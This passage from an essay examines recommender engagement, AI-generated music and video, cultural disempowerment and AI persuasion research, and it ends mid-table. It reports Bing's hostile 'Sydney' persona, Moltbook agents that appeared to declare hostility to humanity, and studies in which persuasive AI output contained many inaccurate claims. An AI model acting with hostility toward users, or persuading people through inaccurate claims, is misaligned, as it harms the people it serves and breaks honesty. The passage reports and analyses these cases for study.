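A recommender can also deal with boredom by showing nothing for a while. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, worked out when a platform should tell people to pause if it wants as much engagement as possible. They used equations that ecologists developed for predators and prey, with the rate at which a person requests items in place of the number of predators and the person's interest in place of the prey. Interest makes requests more frequent, watching uses interest up, and interest grows back by itself.

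Let α be the rate at which the habit fades without new content, and β the pull of the content when interest is full. The platform should answer a share 1 − 2α/β of requests with a break, or none if that is negative. The table applies this formula to three people, with requests and items watched per unit of time given relative to how fast interest recovers.

| | α/β = 0.2 | α/β = 0.4 | α/β = 0.5 |
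|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests answered with a break | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Requests without breaks | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Requests with the best share of breaks | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Items watched without breaks | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Items watched with the best share of breaks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The platform suggests breaks only to people its content grips strongly. The person in the first column comes back 56% more often but watches 38% fewer items. Whether this benefits both sides depends on what the platform counts. Saig and Rosenfeld's measure of engagement includes requests that the system answers with a break. In the same equations, a platform that earned money from each item watched would never suggest a break, because breaks only reduce the number of items watched.

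Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users built from a million film ratings, and it raised engagement by about 6%. A simpler rule that suggested a break once consumption passed a fixed threshold did almost as well at the best threshold, but a slightly lower threshold reduced engagement. Saig and Rosenfeld argue that long-term engagement and well-being are closely linked, but they measured only engagement in the simulation.

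One attempt to reduce late-night viewing increased it instead. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of its users, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks.

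Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from viewers' responses to the clips that many of them liked celebrity content, which it had rarely offered them, and then supplied more. Only about 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so the increase among people who saw one must have been several times larger than the group's average, which is a lot for a single clip of under 30 seconds. The campaign clearly didn't get people to bed, but the experiment can't show whether viewers were worse off, since better-chosen videos may have been worth staying up for.

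### Bringing people back

Platforms increasingly train their systems to retain users over weeks or months. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, does this. Return visits come too late to be a convenient training signal, so the company looked for behaviour within a day's use that predicts whether an occasional user will become a regular one. Saving images and exploring several topics in depth were good signs, while skimming many topics was a bad sign once the researchers adjusted for how much people had seen.

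Pinterest then rewarded its ranking software for images that lead to deeper sessions, and penalised images that people open and abandon almost at once. It also doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with an image unlike anything in their existing interests. In the rotation model, moving people into new interests is a way to lower q. Pinterest deployed the changes, though the gains were small. The reward for new interests raised time spent by 0.15%, and the reward for deeper sessions raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%.

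Pinterest's first version of the penalty improved the overall figures, but longer measurement showed that occasional users were becoming less active. The company fixed this by setting a different threshold for them. A platform that judged the change only by its immediate results would have kept the first version. But the tests lasted about a month, while Pandora's listeners took more than a year to finish reacting to extra adverts.

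Spotify and Pinterest have similar aims. Spotify uses a "stickiness" model to forecast how strong a listening habit a person will form with an item, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025). *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a method for Pinterest's search results that favours items people are likely to save and come back to. A company that plans this far ahead has good reason to avoid tiring or annoying people, because it loses revenue when they leave.

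It is less clear that people who keep coming back are better off. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, suggests that higher retention should reflect greater benefit to consumers, but it makes no precise claim about that benefit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) explains why retention and benefit can diverge. In its model, people go straight on to the next item when the current one appeals to impulse, and consider whether to stay only when it doesn't. Longer sessions may therefore mean that the content has improved or that people are acting more on impulse.

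Recommendations can help people find things they value. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains over a plain list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. But engagement is a poor guide to other benefits. Deng and colleagues used a language model to score 150,000 short videos for how deeply they explain their subject. Thirteen recommender systems chose videos that scored barely higher than a random selection. The scores were based only on text such as captions and transcripts, so they probably missed some depth in the visuals.

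A platform that values future viewing as much as present viewing can still take too much of a person's time. In the rotation model with an unlimited library and a quarter of satiation shared, suppose the viewer also has a book that is worth 2 per slot and never gets dull.

| Slots filled with videos | Every slot | One in two | One in three | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from each video | 1.50 | 2.33 | 2.61 | – |
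| Average per slot, videos only | 1.50 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Average per slot, videos and book | 1.50 | 2.17 | 2.20 | 2.00 |

A platform that maximises the total enjoyment its videos provide, over any length of time, fills every slot with a video. The viewer would do best with a video in one of every three slots, and would be better off watching no videos than watching only videos. Someone who carefully compared the video with the book would pick up the book. The platform's plan works on people who stay as long as the next video is better than nothing, as they might when acting on impulse. The platform records when each person left but not what they could have been doing instead, so planning further ahead doesn't bring the book into its calculations.

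## How has AI-made culture fared so far?

Generative AI lets a platform offer an endless supply of content, and since 2025 several companies have released products that do this. These products have mostly not attracted audiences, but some of the reasons have little to do with boredom.

### Half of new music, hardly any of the listening

The best figures on music come from Deezer, a French streaming service that uses software to detect tracks made entirely by AI. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 such tracks a day, which was more than half of all uploads on peak days in June 2026. At three minutes a track, it would take about six months to play one day's AI uploads without a break. Deezer reports that its detector misses about two in every thousand AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in ten thousand human tracks, so detection errors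 hardly affect these figures.

The share has grown about fivefold since Deezer began counting in January 2025. The table's June 2026 figure comes from Deezer itself, and the earlier figures come from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* and Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

| | Jan 2025 | Apr 2025 | Jan 2026 | Spring 2026 | Jun 2026 |
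|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of daily uploads | 10% | 18% | 39% | 44% | over 50% on peak days |

AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and most of those streams are fraudulent. The fraudulent share was as high as 85% in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. At 85%, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Fraud also explains why people upload so much music that hardly anybody plays. Streaming services typically pay for music from a shared pool in proportion to streams, so a fraudster can make money by uploading tracks and having bots play them. Spreading a million plays across a thousand songs is less conspicuous than giving them all to one unknown song, and AI makes the thousand songs almost free to produce. Since these uploaders aren't trying to please listeners, their output is weak evidence of how appealing AI music could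 be.

Another reason Deezer's figures are a poor measure of demand is that the company keeps AI tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, which it says is why they get a low share of streams. It had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) announced a switch that will also let users hide AI music from search results. Comparing uploads with streams also favors human musicians, because people spend much of their listening time on older songs and many human uploads go unheard too. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

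People may hear more AI music than they realise. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey covering eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. However, many people could have at least one AI track even if such tracks were rare. If each newcomer's playlists held 500 tracks and the AI ones were scattered at random, 57% of newcomers would have at least one even if AI made only one track in every 600.

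Attitudes to AI music have become more negative. In a survey by the research company Luminate, interest in it fell between May and November 2025, mainly because people who had been positive turned against it (Michigan Public, 2025). About a third were indifferent. In Deezer's survey, the share of streaming users who would try fully AI-generated music out of curiosity fell from 66% to 61% in a year. One of Deezer's researchers told Michigan Public that they had looked for a new musical scene or a generational shift behind the AI streams and found neither.

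Dislike of AI music only keeps people away from it if they can recognise it, and 97% of people in Deezer's blind test could not tell two AI songs from one human song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, flipping a coin for each song would have failed only about 88% of the time. Consumers' resistance therefore depends heavily on whether AI music is labelled.

### Feeds made only of AI video

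OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI video clips, in September 2025. It topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Its best-known feature let people put realistic digital versions of themselves into clips.

Downloads of OpenAI's Sora video app peaked at about 3.3 million in November and had fallen to about 1.1 million by February, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI discontinues Sora* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports a 32% drop in December alone, a month when most apps do well. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked near one million and then fell by more than half. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026 and shut the app on 26 April, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

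A sceptic would predict roughly this course for a novelty, but OpenAI had other reasons to close the app. Users filled it with deepfakes of celebrities and politicians, and copyright owners objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, reports that staff worried that low-quality clips would damage the company's brand. OpenAI also wanted the computing power for coding and business products, where Anthropic was competing hard.

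Users may have left Sora mainly because they tired of making videos, rather than of watching them. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* reported early on that people who loved the app browsed the feed but were drawn mainly to making videos. Someone who has put their friends on the moon and in a Viking battle may feel they have done what the app is for. If so, Sora's decline shows how quickly people tire of a toy, and is weaker evidence of how quickly they tire of AI films or series.

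Meta launched a rival feed, Vibes, inside its Meta AI app in the same month. The app's daily users rose from 775,000 to 2.7 million in four weeks, according to Tubefilter (2025). Molla, in *Meta's Vibes AI video feed has 2 million daily active users*, reports that figure for Vibes itself, compared with about 673,000 for Sora that November. Threads had 150 million daily users and all Meta's apps together had 3.5 billion, so only about one in 1,750 of Meta's daily users opened Vibes. The feed was apparently still running when OpenAI announced Sora's closure, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*.

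These figures leave out AI clips in ordinary feeds, which probably reach far more viewers than either app did. By August 2026, some platforms had started to push back against AI slop that their own tools had helped create, according to *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026).

A few AI-made characters have held an audience. The "Italian brainrot" creatures of early 2025, such as Tralalero Tralala, a shark in trainers, spread on TikTok and then into toys and *Steal a Brainrot*, one of the most popular games on Roblox. People gave the creatures names, rhymes and rivalries and kept adding new ones. AI images started the craze, but it lasted because people could take part in it, which they can't do with a feed of finished clips.

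### More articles, few of them prominent

AI may already write most new text on the web. Elgammal (2026), in *'Visual elevator music'*, says that a new web article is now more likely to come from an AI than from a person. The marketing firm Graphite reached a similar estimate in 2025, but found that people had written about 86% of the articles in Google's search results. Search results are only a rough guide to what people read, and counts of articles miss the text that people get directly from chatbots, which may be the most widely read AI writing.

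### Left alone, the images become alike

In January 2026 Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau published an experiment that suggests why AI output might tire people quickly. One AI system drew a picture from a prompt, another wrote a caption for the picture, and the first drew a new picture from the caption, over and over. Elgammal, a computer scientist who studies AI and creativity, writes that the pictures soon became moody cityscapes, grand buildings or pastoral landscapes, whatever the first prompt was and however much randomness the researchers allowed. The researchers called such results "visual elevator music". One run began with a prime minister studying strategy papers and trying to win support for a fragile peace deal, and ended with a formal room that had nobody in it.

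Elgammal attributes the result to translation between words and pictures, which loses detail each time, so that only the most stable and familiar elements survive many rounds. People who described and redrew each other's pictures would lose detail too. The common worry that models will decay by training on their own output doesn't explain the result, because the systems learned nothing new during the experiment.

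The number of rounds matters a great deal. If each round kept 80% of what makes a picture distinctive and replaced the rest with something typical, 11% would be left after ten rounds and about 1% after twenty. Most people who use an image generator stop after a round or two and pick the result they like, so the experiment probably exaggerates how alike their pictures are. A feed that selects for clicks would also reject the empty room. However, Elgammal thinks the same pull acts more weakly whenever people choose among options a model offers, and cites a study that found AI-written lesson plans drifting towards the conventional.

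Sameness should speed up habituation because boredom with one thing spreads to others that resemble it. Suppose a person watches 240 clips of 30 seconds each in a day. If the clips fall into 240 different kinds, each kind has a whole day to recover before it returns. If they fall into 12 kinds, each kind returns about every six minutes, even though every clip is new. In the rotation model with shared satiation, adding more clips of the same 12 kinds doesn't fix this.

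People can also tire faster of varied things when they group them together, as the volunteers did with photographs under general headings. A viewer who thinks of each clip as "another AI video" may tire of sunsets after watching dancing cats. Many listeners seem to be starting to group AI music in this way. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 54% expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic-sounding tracks to streaming services, three percentage points more than a year earlier.

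### The argument over the Ghibli pictures

In March 2025 OpenAI added a better image generator to ChatGPT, and people used it to redraw family photographs, internet jokes and news pictures in the soft style of Studio Ghibli, which made *Spirited Away*. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel argued that the flood of copies was draining the style of meaning. Psychologists call this effect semantic satiation when it happens to a word that someone keeps repeating. Hoel thinks mass imitation does the same to a whole culture, even when the copies are poor, as long as they are close enough to the original to count as repetition.

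Hoel relies on the same process as the sceptics but sees it as a harm. Boredom may end a craze for AI pictures, but if it spreads from the copies to the films they imitate, people lose something they valued, and those who made the copies bear almost none of that loss.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in an essay called *The Colors of Her Coat*. The title comes from a description of the Virgin Mary in G. K. Chesterton's poem *The Ballad of the White Horse*. Medieval painters coloured Mary's robe with ultramarine, a rare and costly blue made from a stone mined in Afghanistan. Anyone can now see that blue on a screen, and few people are amazed by it. Alexander argues that technology has made one wonder after another common in this way, and that AI pictures are only the latest case. If becoming common ruins a wonder, people had lost most of theirs long before 2025. Following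 Chesterton, Alexander answers that people can learn to see a common thing as if for the first time, and that doing so is partly up to them.

Hoel and Alexander agree that repetition dulls pleasure, but they disagree about whether a person can reverse the dulling. The experiment with favourite choruses partly supports both. People's boredom lasted for weeks, as Hoel would expect, but prompting them to recall other artists removed it, which suggests that boredom depends a good deal on what people have in mind. Since the volunteers needed that prompt, Alexander's remedy may help people who make the effort but do little for everyone else.

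Nobody seems to have tested whether people who saw hundreds of the pictures now enjoy the films less. They may not, because habituation can be specific to a setting, and watching a two-hour story in a cinema is very different from looking at a picture on a phone for a few seconds.

### Does cheap searching raise the bar?

Hoel fears that AI pictures will bore people, but others who write about slop online fear that the pictures will make people harder to please. They say AI pictures tend to exaggerate features such as symmetry, cuteness and sex appeal. Because each picture costs almost nothing, a creator can test many versions, aim at tiny audiences and respond to the news within hours. They argue that everything else then has to be more striking to get noticed, and that people get used to the stronger pictures and start to judge real faces and events against them.

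The first part of this argument, that making more attempts raises the appeal of the best one, can be quantified. Suppose the appeal of a creator's attempts follows a bell curve and the creator can tell which attempt is best. The table shows how many standard deviations the best attempt lies above the average.

| Versions tried | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
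| Appeal of the best one | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

More searching always helps, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Going from ten versions to 1,000 improves the best one by 1.7 standard deviations. Going from 1,000 to a million adds only slightly less, but takes a thousand times as many versions. If the cost of a version keeps falling tenfold, the best one keeps improving by about half a standard deviation each time. This assumes that the bell curve stays the same. A better model would raise the whole curve, and a creator who tries odd combinations of features might find a few versions far better than a bell curve would predict, as happened with the altered photographs and one site in a monkey's brain.

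The evidence that people's baselines have shifted is much thinner. Cosmetic surgeons have reported patients who ask for an "AI face". During the 2025 war between Iran and Israel, pro-Iranian accounts spread AI pictures of glamorous Iranian women soldiers, and in April 2026 women paraded in Iran with pink rifles and pink army jeeps. The parades may have copied the pictures, but the Iranian government used images of armed women long before AI, so this link is a guess.

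Critics of the argument reply that trends have always worked this way. Artists, advertisers and propagandists try things, keep what catches on and then overdo it until the public loses interest. The internet had already multiplied the number of people doing this, and several styles associated with AI have gone out of fashion through overuse. On this view, AI only speeds up a familiar cycle.

The loudness war supports the critics up to a point, because listeners eventually objected to the exaggerated loudness and producers backed off. But a faster pace can matter by itself when people take a year or so to learn to resist a tactic that producers can replace in a week. It also matters who looks for new styles. When thousands of people with odd tastes make a culture, some of them ignore the fashion and supply the next one. If they all work through the same few models, which train on similar material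 and increasingly on each other's output, fewer people may do this, and tastes could drift a long way in one direction before anything corrected them.

### How much the early failures can tell us

The early failures are good evidence that volume alone doesn't win attention. Deezer's listeners ignored tens of millions of AI-made tracks, and fewer than one in a thousand of Meta's users watched Vibes daily. These failures are much weaker evidence about the appeal of later AI content, because AI content could have a small share of hits even if it were only slightly worse than human work.

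Suppose AI and human musicians upload equal numbers of tracks, and the appeal of each group's tracks follows a bell curve of the same width. Suppose also that a hit is a track at least as appealing as the top 1 in 10,000 human tracks.

| Appeal of the average AI track, compared with the average human one | 1 standard deviation lower | 0.5 lower | 0.25 lower | Equal | 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
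| AI share of hits | 1% | 11% | 27% | 50% | 87% |

Halving the gap would raise a 1% share to 11%, so a share that small need not mean total rejection. The exact percentages mean little, because real hits also depend on promotion, luck and loyal fans. Still, AI-made culture could plausibly go from negligible to common within a few model generations.

Sound quality may already matter less than who made the music. If almost nobody can pick out the AI songs in a blind test, better audio won't win over people who want a human artist. In Deezer's survey, 54% said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% would accept the artist using AI to produce, mix or master tracks. If AI succeeds mainly as a tool for known artists, Deezer's figures for AI's share of uploads and streams won't show it, because they include only music made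 entirely by AI.

Both video feeds mostly showed people clips that other users had made, so neither tested personalised content in its strongest form. A system that generated clips for one viewer and adjusted each new clip to that viewer's responses would be closer to the monkey experiments, in which researchers designed each image from the responses of the animal that would see it. Such a system might also avoid the sameness that tires people, if it learned which differences each viewer notices.

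High costs held back AI video apps in 2026. Sora reportedly cost $1 million a day to run, or $2 for each of its 500,000 daily users. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, or roughly 16 cents a day for each of its 3.5 billion daily users. Generation would have to become about 13 times cheaper for an app like Sora to cover its costs with advertising at Meta's rate, though a smaller drop would be enough if each clip had many viewers. Prices for text models of a given quality have fallen by more than that in a couple of years, but video needs far more computation.

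In a fairer test of AI music, a large streaming service would recommend AI tracks on the same terms as human ones, remove the bots, and record whether people came back to the same artists months later. Deezer can't run that test as long as it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations.

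## Does a limit on consumption limit influence?

AI-made songs and videos may become far more popular than they were in 2026, but nobody can spend more than 24 hours a day on them. A steady intake can keep doing damage, as it does to the drinker on nine glasses a night, so this limit is a weak basis for a sceptic to infer that the harm is limited too. It is an even weaker basis for inferring a limit on influence, because what people come to believe or do also depends on what fills those hours and who chose it.

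Some influence takes almost no time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults either read a 200-word political message written by an AI model or discussed the issue with one. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the message moved opinions by about 7 percentage points and the conversation by about 10. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while 200 words take about a minute to read, so a minute of reading had roughly 70% of the effect of nine minutes of conversation, at least immediately afterwards.

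AI's share of media time can also grow while the total stays fixed. Americans spend about 3.5 hours a day on media as their main activity. If AI systems make a tenth of that media now and half of it in ten years, people's exposure to AI-made media would rise fivefold, but time-use surveys would show no change.

### Customs that needed living hosts

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about the loss of a different limit, culture's dependence on people. They treat beliefs, practices and works of art as variants that compete and spread, somewhat as genes do. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and currencies do. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or coercing people into taking part. Until now both kinds have needed people to carry them, so a custom that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to its neighbours.

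For example, the Shakers, an American religious sect, forbade sex, so they could replace members who died only by converting outsiders and taking in orphans. When recruits stopped coming, the sect shrank to a handful of members.

Suppose each follower of a custom recruits two others per generation, but the custom ruins a share h of its followers before they recruit anyone. Each generation is then 2(1 − h) times the size of the last. If AI systems also recruit 1,000 people per generation, regardless of how existing followers fare, and h is more than one half, the size of each generation settles at 1,000/(2h − 1).

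| Share of followers ruined, h | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers left after five generations, starting from 1,000, without AI | 328 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Followers in the long run, with AI recruiting | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 |

The most harmful customs vanish fastest when they attract no one from outside, but a custom that keeps drawing in outsiders keeps followers even if it ruins everyone who adopts it. Rabies similarly kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but persists because it circulates in dogs, bats and other animals.

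The old limit did little to protect followers of a harmful custom, since the custom disappeared only when they did. Recruitment from outside isn't new either, as tobacco firms have long advertised for new smokers to replace those who died. But they paid for the adverts with money from living smokers, so they still needed enough customers who were healthy enough to earn and spend. AI makes recruiting cheaper, which weakens this link to human welfare. The link would weaken further if most income stopped going to people, which is why Kulveit and colleagues tie their argument about culture to one about the economy. As long as people pay for AI systems, directly or through advertising, part of the old limit remains.

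### Audiences that are not people

AI systems could also be an audience. A person has limited attention each day, but anyone who can pay for the computing power can run more copies of an AI agent. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to adapt to this audience by favouring whatever AI systems can easily understand and pass on. Human creators might cater to AI systems, as they already do to recommendation algorithms.

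An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training material for later models. Llama 3.1, from a different company, could behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and AI companies now usually train or adjust their models to prevent this behaviour.

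Software already does much of the web's reading. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports an estimate from the internet company Cloudflare that automated systems make 57.5% of requests for web content. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a much lower figure from the firm 51Degrees, which counts only AI bots. Neither figure measures influence, because a bot that copies a page may do nothing further with it.

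Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026, offers a better test. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed its first eight months, in which about 185,000 active agents wrote over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Attention to posts faded much as it does among people on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post drawing new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

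According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the agents' software typically woke them every four hours or more to look at the forum, and they mostly found one another through new posts. Posts could therefore fade because newer ones replaced them, so the fading doesn't show that the agents got bored. A different design might keep old posts active for much longer.

The size of this machine audience also depended on people. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 at the launch and then fell by more than 90%, probably because their owners lost interest. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Some agents had seemed to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, which made news around the world, but Li traced none of the six viral episodes to a clearly autonomous agent. Li looked at timing, because agents on a timer post at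 regular intervals, and found that 55% of the frequent posters were too irregular to be running on one. Irregular posting is only indirect evidence that a person was involved, but irregular posters were also the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to log their agents in again.

Even so, the agents' votes seem to have shaped what the agents wrote. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents over a month, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that their later posts drifted from the personalities their owners had given them. On Moltbook, a post with twice as many comments gets only about 73% more upvotes, compared with about twice as many on Reddit, the human forum that Moltbook copies.

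Culture that only machines read can still affect people if it spreads beyond the site where it was posted. A sceptic could fairly argue that ten thousand posts a day read only by software may be as harmless as any other log file, provided they stay where they are. But people shared screenshots of posts on Moltbook, and speculators drove up the price of a related cryptocurrency by 1,800%. Machine culture could also reach people through training data, as Sydney did, or through agents that shop, book and choose reading matter for their owners. A taste that spreads among such agents could affect millions of people who never see the discussion in which it formed.

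### Marginal but thriving

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, human culture might flourish more than ever and still lose its influence. They compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. AI systems would make most entertainment and education and choose what each person sees. They accept that this is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to correct the culture if it drifted in a harmful direction.

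In absolute disempowerment, people would no longer benefit. Culture might change too fast for anyone to follow, or AI systems might use people as a resource in ideological conflicts that people barely understand. The warning about superstimuli applies to this more extreme case.

All five of the sceptic's limits could hold in a world of relative disempowerment. People could watch for the same 3.5 hours, get bored at the usual rate and stop when they'd had enough, yet have little say in what came next. This outcome doesn't require stronger stimuli, so evidence that stimuli have stopped getting stronger can't rule it out.

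*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a process in which AI displaces people from making, selecting, passing on and arguing over culture, until culture no longer mainly serves them and they can no longer tell that this has happened. Sahoo thinks this is more dangerous than losing a job or a vote, because people notice those losses. Culture shapes what people want, so someone whose tastes have shifted may simply feel content.

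If contentment can be a symptom of capture, as the last part of the definition implies, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against capture. People's tastes have always come from the culture around them, and a change of taste is not a loss just because software helped to cause it. For now, people do notice AI's role, and Deezer's surveys found that they increasingly dislike it.

Sahoo proposes an index that would make part of the claim testable. It is a weighted average of four measures:

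- the share of widely consumed works that people mainly made, weighted by the attention they get
- the share of decisions about what to distribute that people make
- how much people interact with each other rather than with AI
- how diverse AI-made and AI-selected culture is, compared with human culture

The production and distribution scores can be very different for the same service. On Deezer, where listeners rarely play the AI uploads, people would score above 99% on production. On a video feed where software ranks every clip, people would score close to zero on distribution even if they had made all the clips. The index doesn't include hours of use. It also doesn't measure welfare, so a library with a good automated catalogue would score worse than one with a bad catalogue made by people.

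### How far can persuasion go?

Sceptics have better evidence on persuasion than on culture as a whole. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested them in a survey of 25,982 adults. Messages from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The two most advanced models were hardly more persuasive than models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which were probably at least 20 times smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and the best models already did both perfectly.

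The 2025 experiments extended this to conversations, with 19 models, 707 issues and 76,977 people. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, adding ten points through scale alone would take about two million times as much computing power.

Other methods gained more with fewer resources. Two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a small open model write at least 12 versions of each reply and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that the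 best combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, though about 30% of the model's factual claims would be inaccurate.

Readers' time limits how much influence an AI can gain by making more factual claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models were more persuasive than every group they were tested against, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so tripling the number of claims was worth about 4 points. At full speed, the AI wrote about 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation, which take seven or eight minutes to read. People also need time to type,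 so there is little room to triple the number of claims again.

The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but people who use a chatbot every day have many conversations. If twelve conversations each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, opinions would move by about 23 points. If each conversation had half the effect of the one before, the total would stay below 3.8 points, however many there were. Nobody seems to have measured which is closer to the truth.

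Changing what people do may be easier than changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations of about seven minutes in which a model tried to get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, these conversations raised signing by 19.7 points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. All eight persuasion strategies tested raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, which suggests that getting people into the conversation is the harder task. The researchers paid participants to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort.

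This supports the sceptic, since finite attention would then limit influence. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, including about politics, so an assistant they rely on doesn't have to win their attention. The companies that build these assistants also decide which positions a model will argue for, and a limit on how far one conversation moves a person doesn't restrict that choice. Two campaigns using the same model might cancel each other out, but a campaign for a view the model won't defend would get no help from it.

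### Can resistance evolve?

Another reply is that people who resist superstimuli will eventually outnumber those who don't. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a version of this argument in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006). He suggests that humans have found no sign of alien civilisations in such a large, old galaxy because the aliens got addicted to computer games. Technology supplies the cues of survival and reproduction more easily than the real thing, and Miller thinks most intelligent species devote more and more to their pleasures and less to their children until they die out.

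Some lineages might escape. If self-control is partly inherited and people with more of it have more children, their descendants will gradually replace everyone else. Miller believes that religious fundamentalists and anti-consumerist activists have already started this process by cutting themselves off from mass entertainment.

The standard formula for selection on an inherited trait gives an idea of the speed. The trait's average changes each generation by its heritability (the share of its variation that comes from genes) times the strength of selection. Suppose heritability is 0.4 and a generation lasts 28 years.

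| Extra children for each standard deviation of resistance | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the average per generation, in standard deviations | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Years to raise the average by one standard deviation | 700 | 230 | 140 |

Resistance can spread faster if parents also teach it. A community that makes up 1% of the population and grows twice as fast as everyone else would reach half of it in about 185 years. If a quarter of the community's children left in each generation, reaching half would take about 320 years. A platform that changed its tactics every month would change them 336 times in one 28-year generation.

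Research on parasites helps show when resistance is beneficial. Parasites that alter their hosts' behaviour usually harm them, and some get the host eaten by a predator that the parasite needs to infect next. *Behavior out of control* notes that this harm should lead to an arms race, and that there are signs that hosts can resist. The benefit of resisting also depends on the size of the loss. A host usually gains more by detecting a cuckoo chick, which kills the host's own young, than a cowbird chick, which grows up beside them.

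In 2001 Øistein Holen and colleagues modelled parasites that imitate something the host benefits from, such as its own chick, but exaggerate the signal. They found that strong exaggeration can last only while parasites are rare. When parasites are common, hosts that treat an unusually strong signal as a warning outcompete hosts that trust it.

Suppose the call strengths of real chicks and parasites follow bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for parasites, and feeding a parasite harms a host as much as rejecting a real chick. If a share r of chicks are parasites, the host should reject the typical parasite once its calls are more than √(2 ln((1 − r)/r)) standard deviations stronger than a typical real chick's.

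| Share of chicks that are parasites | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
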